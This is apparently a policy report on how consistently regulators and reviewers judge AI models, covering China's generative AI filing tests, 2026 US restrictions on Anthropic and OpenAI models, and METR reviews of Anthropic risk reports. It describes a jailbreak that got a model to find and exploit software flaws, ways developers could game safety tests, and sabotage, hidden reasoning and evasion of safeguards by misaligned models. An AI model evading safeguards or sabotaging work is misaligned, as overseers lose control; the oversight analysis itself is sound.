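Researchers have hardly tested the protocol as a whole. Its inventors relied mainly on research into job interviews, starting with Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions, before they gave an overall impression of a recruit. The new interviews predicted soldiers' performance better than the old ones, and the final impression did about as well as the six ratings combined. In a 2022 review, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between interview scores and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structured interviews also ask every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring can't explain the whole difference.

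Grant review gives some reason for caution. When Pier and colleagues did their study, NIH reviewers rated five criteria separately, along with the whole application, and still barely agreed on applications of similar quality. But each reviewer gave all of these ratings, so the process lacked the independence that the protocol calls for. The FDA's benefit-risk framework also separates the issues but leaves one team to weigh them.

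### When everyone knows the pass mark

A checklist can also fail because the reviewer knows how each mark will affect the result. Las Vegas inspectors fill in a two-page checklist and convert the violations into points, and a restaurant with more than 10 points loses its A grade. Until 2013, each minor violation added one point. After that, inspectors still recorded minor violations, but they added no points. Makofske compared the two periods to see whether inspectors had been leaving violations out.

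Restaurants that already had exactly 10 points from serious violations would have lost their A over a single minor one. Makofske estimates that before the change, inspectors left out about 90% of the minor violations at these restaurants, and 38–39% at restaurants with 8 to 10 points. It is unlikely that restaurants near the line were just trying harder to avoid minor violations, because they could hardly have known in advance how many serious ones the inspector would find. A similar drop just below the limit for a B also suggests that the inspectors were responsible.

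King County had a related problem when it introduced public restaurant ratings in 2017. Ho and Elias report that inspectors began citing fewer critical violations, but independent observers who were not grading the restaurants found no matching improvement in food handling. A licensing reviewer who knew that one more failed item would block a famous company's AI model might also be tempted to pass that item. The office could reduce this temptation by having one group score the items and another apply the pass mark.

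Applicants also adapt to checklists. Ho and Sherman describe how some US schools, when graded on test results, moved more students into categories that did not count towards the grade. Teachers concentrated on the students most likely to affect the grade, and some cheated. An AI developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them without making it much safer. China's registration system gives developers a clear target by setting numerical pass marks for its tests.

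An agency could publish the subjects it will test and keep the questions secret, as examiners do. It could also use a checklist for items that two people can look up or measure, such as how many hours the red team worked or whether it tested a fine-tuned version. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) reports that inspectors in King County cited critical violations much more consistently than lesser ones, so a checklist may work better for the most important items even if reviewers still often disagree over details. But if the last item asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reviewers will still have to rely on their own judgment to answer it.

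## China's registration of generative AI services

China's approval system for AI relies more on a checklist with published pass marks than on a reviewer's view of acceptable risk. Since August 2023, companies have needed government clearance before offering the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator. This is the longest-running approval system for generative AI, so it should be the best source of evidence on how consistent AI reviewers are, but the government publishes only its approvals.

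### From self-assessment to approval

Seven national authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, not internal research and use. A service needs a security assessment and a government filing if it could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The rules don't define either criterion, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the requirement applies to all public-facing AI services.

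"Filing" sounds like paperwork, but Pi and colleagues classify it as pre-market approval. A company that doesn't complete it may be unable to launch, and can face fines or removal from app stores. The procedure has three main steps:

1. The company tests its own service against a technical standard. It submits a report along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data.
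2. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, examines the application and tests the service. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations and tests at this stage, which have no explicit legal basis.
3. The national CAC makes the final decision and issues a filing number, which the company must display.

Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot was open to everyone by September 2023, after the government approved its filing, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). The *Financial Times* described the reviews in July 2024. Officials asked models about politics and President Xi Jinping, as Euronews (2024) relates. Auditors also visited large companies and startups and examined their training data, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*

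### The checklist and its pass marks

The first version of the checklist was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In November 2025, a national standard replaced it as the benchmark. This was *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The organizations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which also have to pass the test.

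The standard sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
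| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state and the promotion of violence. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others cover commercial violations and individual rights such as privacy. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid every sensitive subject.

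The 90% mark, which may look low for a safety test, applies to the model's raw output before any filter. Much of the censorship in Chinese services happens after training. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of it vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. A service's approval is therefore weak evidence of how its model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it without the filters.

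The 90% is also an average over all the risks. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism and still pass easily if it did well on the rest.

### How the sample can decide the result

A service that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse is one percentage point short of the pass mark, but it would still pass about 28% of the time if a tester drew 300 of these questions at random from a very large bank. To pass, it must wrongly answer no more than 15. It would wrongly answer 18 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 (√(300 × 0.06 × 0.94)). If two provincial offices each drew their own 300 questions, they would reach different results about 40% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72), even if they graded every answer identically.

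A service that deserves to pass can also fail. If its true error rate were 4% on each of the two refusal tests, it would pass each one about 85% of the time. It needs to pass both, which would happen about 72% of the time if the results were unrelated.

Luck matters only near the pass mark, since a service that refused 98% of forbidden questions would almost never fail. Companies can test their models in advance and aim well above the minimum. A smaller, fixed bank of questions also reduces the role of luck, though it is easier to train for. If the 300 questions came from a bank of 500, of which the service would refuse 94%, its chance of passing would fall from 28% to about 17%.

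Differences in grading could matter more than the choice of questions. One of the 31 risks is "harming the national image", and the standard leaves the detailed grading rules to whoever builds the question bank. Suppose a lenient grader finds 8% of a model's answers unacceptable and a strict one finds 12%. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10%, the lenient grader would pass the model about 99% of the time and the strict one about 3%. Asking more questions would only make these opposite results more certain. The graders would have to judge answers the same way, which a shared checklist doesn't ensure, as restaurant inspections also showed.

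### What the approval figures reveal

The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 completed filings by the end of October 2026 and 955 "registrations", a lighter procedure for applications that use an already approved model. The figures below combine this notice with totals for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and for early 2026 from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's next bulletin. The figures for 2024 and for May to August 2026 come from subtraction.

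| Period | New filings | Filings per month | New registrations | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | – | 105 | – |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| January–April 2026 | 120 | 30 | 95 | 24 |
| May–August 2026 | 244 | 61 | 201 | 50 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 112 |

Filings per month roughly doubled during 2026. More companies may have applied, or the offices may have worked faster or become more lenient, but it is impossible to tell which from the figures. Policy could also have changed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with the leadership tightening ideological control when it feels strong and giving more room to growth when it does not. If so, a company's chances might depend partly on the year it applies.

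Provincial totals are equally hard to interpret. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that Beijing had more than 200 approved models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total. Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Guangdong announced 36 approvals on November 24, bringing its total to 266. Both places have many AI companies, so high totals don't show that their offices are lenient. To compare approval rates, researchers would need to know how many applications each office received. Even then, the rates could differ because companies apply through the office where they are based, and one province might receive stronger applications than another.

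There is some reason to suspect that local offices are lenient. Pi and colleagues found that several local governments pay subsidies for successful registration, and that Shenzhen, in Guangdong, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Beijing advertises that it ranks first in the national count. A strict provincial office would cost local companies money and could lower its city's ranking. The CAC makes the national decision on full filings, which should limit the effect there, but local offices handle registrations themselves.

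The boundary between registration and filing is another possible source of inconsistency. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, says that a developer who only writes prompts for an approved model may be able to register. Changing the model's weights, or making a material change to its safety layer, is "much more likely" to require a full filing. Two offices could classify the same modified model differently, and the one that treated it as a registration would examine it much less closely. This matters more as registrations grow. In September and October 2026, they outnumbered filings by 224 to 133.

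The CAC doesn't publish waiting times either. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration, but there is no official data to check this against. Some companies have waited much longer. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese regulators didn't approve them until July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Apple also had to arrange for Chinese companies to supply the technology, so the delay doesn't show how long the review took.

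The only direct account of an inconsistent-looking decision comes from one anonymous employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who told the *Financial Times* that the company failed its first round and that "the reason wasn't very clear" (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Staff asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt. This is weak evidence, and it predates the national standard. The company may have fixed a real fault, or it may have been a borderline case that got easier questions the second time.

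The government does not publish refusals, the reasons for them, the number of withdrawn applications or the number of rounds each service needed. Pi and colleagues note that it publishes approvals in Word documents, which researchers must download and compile by hand, and that these contain only basic facts such as the company's name and the product's purpose. Nobody outside the government can therefore measure the overall approval rate, let alone how often two offices would disagree. No published study has had two offices test the same service.

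### Preparing for the test

The most obvious way to game the test is to train a model on the questions. The national standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to "optimize the model", and then test the model again. Training on known failures is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard's testing rules don't require the final questions to differ from the training questions. The official tests can catch memorized answers only if officials use questions the company hasn't seen.

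Companies can also hire agencies to prepare their chatbots for the government's test. *The Wall Street Journal* found a "cottage industry" of such agencies, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. An agency with many clients could learn what each provincial office tends to ask, which would give its clients an advantage over companies with equally safe models. But the agencies may also make applications more alike by spreading knowledge of the rules.

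Companies can also block a whole subject. Asia Business Daily describes services that refuse all questions about Xi. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals discourages this during the test, but a company could add a broader filter after approval. Inspectors would notice only if they tested the live service again.

Repeated attempts also help weak applicants. The service in the earlier example had a 28% chance of passing the refusal test. If it took the test three times, with fresh questions and no improvement, its chance of passing at least once would be about 63%. An AI licensing office could reduce this advantage by counting the results of earlier attempts along with the new one.

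### Content first, wider risks later

The test mainly covers what a service might say. Its 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI, although broad items such as terrorism and illegal content could cover some dangerous answers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that political content had always been the Communist Party's top priority, and that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information when users write in English. Researchers outside China have found that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography, so the test may well work for the content it covers.

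In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but set no test for them. The requirements in the 2025 national standard contain no such instruction. They include more ordinary security work, such as searching models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

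Other measures since 2025 go further. In September 2025, TC260 and the national cybersecurity response center published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Companies don't have to follow this guidance to launch a service. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, new ethics rules rely mainly on institutions to review their own AI research, with outside experts for high-risk cases, and link this work to the filing system.

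Rules for AI services that imitate human personalities took effect in July 2026 (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026), and the CAC's latest batch of approvals includes one such service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's but do not cover AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Testers can count forbidden sentences in a sample of answers, but would need a different kind of test to find out what an agent might do over several days of work.

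## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, the US government openly restricted the newest models of two leading AI companies but did not publish the standard it was applying. China's regulators, by contrast, publish their pass marks but not their refusals.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a two-part review.

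The first part is a set of classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Having one person make the final decision prevents reviewers from disagreeing at that step, but a new director could change the threshold, as at the FDA.

The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order doesn't list possible outcomes, such as approval or refusal, or specify what happens if officials still have concerns on the thirtieth day.

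The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another clause, the order creates no new right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought the NSA director had misclassified its model could not sue on the basis of the order.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short. Because the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, a model that helped people make biological weapons might not qualify for review.

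### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of export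 controls against a particular frontier model.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that NSA reviewers and Amazon executives had raised concerns, and that Commerce cited national security and the risk of diversion, meaning the technology might reach the wrong people.

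Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a fuller explanation that officials gave Axios. One said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The model also had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the concern. According to the company, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new frontier models.

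Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

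By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

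### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, cited security when they asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a preview for around 20 companies on June 26. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

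Neither side described a specific flaw in the model. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model's strongest version had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search for jailbreaks that would work across many requests.

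The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model broadly two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step that offered the best path to a broad release, and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

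Both accounts can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's models off the market after the rival declined to pause a release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of such action made the program voluntary in name only.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
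|---|---|---|
| Government action | Binding export-control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Trigger | Report of a jailbreak | General security concerns |
| Stated standard | National security and diversion risk, no threshold | Security, no threshold |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, then tests by Anthropic and CAISI | OpenAI's tests, then more by CAISI |
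| Duration | 18 days until the controls ended (14 for some Mythos users) | 13 days from preview to broad release |
| Conditions | Reporting duties and cooperation on future releases; controls may return | About 20 approved partners during the preview |
| Appeal | Neither side mentions one; the company negotiated | Neither side mentions one; the company negotiated |

### What the two cases can show about consistency

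A noise audit needs at least two reviewers to judge the same case, but these two cases differed in almost everything that could affect a decision. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly because Amazon had found a specific jailbreak, because Anthropic had already released its models, or because officials disliked the company, and two decisions aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

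The two cases also show little about how strict the government is. Both companies' models were eventually released to the public, but an office that refused half of all models would still approve two in a row a quarter of the time.

The decisions were more alike than their legal forms suggest. Both companies spent part of June offering their strongest model only to partners that the government had approved. CAISI ran tests, and broad access followed within three weeks of the first restriction. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on one test of hacking ability. If officials wanted to hold back any model with such abilities until they had strengthened government systems, they may have applied the same rule to both companies. But they never announced such a rule, so outsiders can't check whether they followed it. Such a rule would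 make the length of a delay depend on how secure the government's networks were as well as on the model.

Anthropic's retests offer a more direct comparison. If finding these vulnerabilities was enough to justify a restriction, the government should also have restricted the weaker models that could find them, but it left those models on the market. Officials could answer that Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a user who got past Fable's safeguards might reach much more dangerous abilities than a weaker model has. Anthropic had already said that the technique unlocked none of those abilities. The company chose and ran the comparison itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but anyone with access to the same models and the Amazon report could repeat it.

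Two parts of the government may also have judged the same safeguards differently. According to Anthropic, government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards before its release, and CAISI later tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the export controls. However, only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion, and CAISI may have formed it after June 12, with more evidence. The two offices were also answering different questions, since very strong safeguards can still leave a risk that an export-control official won't accept.

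Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

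This resembles the separate assessments that Kahneman and colleagues recommend, and it would show where two reviewers disagreed. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's retests are right. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic says it took little more than a request to fix some code. The proposal does not yet set the score at which a government should act, so two officials could agree on all four scores and still make opposite decisions.

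### A finished framework that nobody published

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models it covers and who has seen it.

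Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). British testers had also examined Fable before its release. Reviewing models second leaves British testers less time before a release, and their judgment is less independent if they learn what the Americans concluded.

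In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. By early December, no further restriction on a named model had become public. Officials may have approved every model quickly, companies may have agreed to delays in private, or few models may have gone through the review. These possibilities imply very different approval rates, and the public record doesn't show which is true.

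### Who does the testing

CAISI's position has become less certain since the summer. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

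If AI testers discuss their results with the White House while they are still working, they may never record their first judgments. FDA reviewers usually write theirs down before a senior official can overrule them, and AI testers could do the same.

The published accounts of the 2026 reviews don't include the number of people who tested each model or indicate whether anyone repeated a colleague's tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and left unclear what resources the benchmarking would get. But the order directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The companies also supply some of what the testers need. Anthropic promised a large allocation of computing power and staff to work alongside the testers. This help is practical, but it gives the reviewers another reason to depend on the applicant.

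### The argument over secrecy

In September, a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that secrecy favors the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over competitors that have not.

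The Center for American Progress worries more about political favoritism. It argues that under secret rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, and the center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

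Keeping some of the framework secret makes the tests harder to game and withholds detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities that could help attackers. De Mooy, a policy consultant and one of the framework's critics, agrees that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could therefore tell whether the rules covered their products.

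De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and limit how long a review can take. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. She notes that companies already have such rights under ordinary export controls. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what it decided.

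Written reasons would improve consistency the most, because outsiders could compare them across models, as they now can with the FDA's refusal letters. Her proposal to allow a model's release when the review time runs out is riskier. It would put the burden on the reviewers, and the patent and drug evidence suggests that hurried reviewers in that position approve too much. The government could reduce this risk by starting the review period only once it had everything it needed from the developer.

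### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* would leave much of the work to independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. The July draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists Representative Jay Obernolte as its sponsor. Its backers have since revised the bill, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

The largest developers would each retain a verifier, which would report at least every six months. To be in this group, a developer and its affiliates would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would assess the developer's safety policies, its monitoring and its response to risks it had found. Other large developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework.

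The verifier would mainly have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. This is a clearer standard than "national security", but applying it requires estimates that no test can supply. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might contribute to a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 1%. A verifier who put the probability at 0.5% would expect $5 billion in losses and find the risk acceptable, while one who put it at 2% would expect $20 billion and find it unacceptable. Even verifiers who agreed about the danger could disagree about the benefits.

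Verifiers could also disagree about the definitions. The draft counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available". It separately excludes information available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main defense of Fable was that other AI models could do the same things. One verifier might accept that defense because those models are publicly available, while another might reject it because they are foundation models.

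Verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and methods when they applied for a license. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, and panels of experts in specific catastrophic risks would advise it on granting and revoking licenses. The panels could make the verifiers' methods more alike, but they would not be responsible for settling disagreements about a particular model.

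The draft tries to offset the pressure on verifiers to please the developers that hire them. Verifiers would have to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Being too strict is not a ground for revocation. Some verifiers might therefore protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, while others might be lenient to keep a client, and a developer's result could depend on which kind it hired.

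### Outside auditors and state audits

A voluntary accord reached in September between the White House and AI companies relies on auditors instead. On December 3 its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on the first deadlines. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

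Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor. Six auditors could therefore apply six different standards, so favorable reports on two companies would not show that they were equally safe. The government could make the reports easier to compare by giving every auditor the same core questions.

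Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A developer could release a model and replace it with a newer one before the next audit was due, so an annual audit is not equivalent to a license.

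## Experts judging the same frontier AI evidence

An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework, as Illinois will require, must still decide whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. Outside experts have begun similar work, reviewing companies' safety arguments, grading the same companies and testing the same models. But no published study has had two independent teams judge the same frontier safety case, so the evidence on agreement is indirect. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents and reviews developers' claims about them.

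### Agreement after revision

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal Anthropic team and METR each reviewed the argument. Both accepted the overall risk level but doubted parts of the reasoning.

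METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates 16 claims separately. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, and it found no flaw serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion. Nine of the claims concerned particular routes to catastrophe, such as leaking the model or poisoning a successor's training data. A model too weak to carry out complex plans would be unlikely to succeed by any of these routes, so the 16 agreements are not all independent.

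METR had read a draft of the internal review, so the two reviews were not independent either. Anthropic also revised its report in response to criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. The revisions probably improved the report, but anyone who compared only the final documents would overestimate how much the reviewers had agreed at first.

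In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the use of a staff survey. METR published this review with an updated version written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, and listed the differences. A licensing office that kept both versions of each review could measure how much reviewers agreed before and after the applicant responded.

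### Same verdict, different reasons

In the 2025 review, METR fully agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks. It was less sure that the model couldn't hide its reasoning or that it had no stable, dangerous goals. Anthropic relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR thought the model could in theory do significant "instinctual" reasoning toward harmful ends without writing it down, but considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

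The same difference mattered more with stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, as low. Anthropic argued that the models had limited ability to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It had raised the rating from "very low" but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support that label.

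In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

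An example shows why the reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough to cause one, misaligned, and able to get past its safeguards. The developer and the reviewer agree about the model's capability but not about the other two conditions. The license allows a risk of at most 1%.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | 50% |
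| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Total risk if the chance that it is capable enough is 1% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Total risk if the chance that it is capable enough is 50% | 0.25% | 12.5% |

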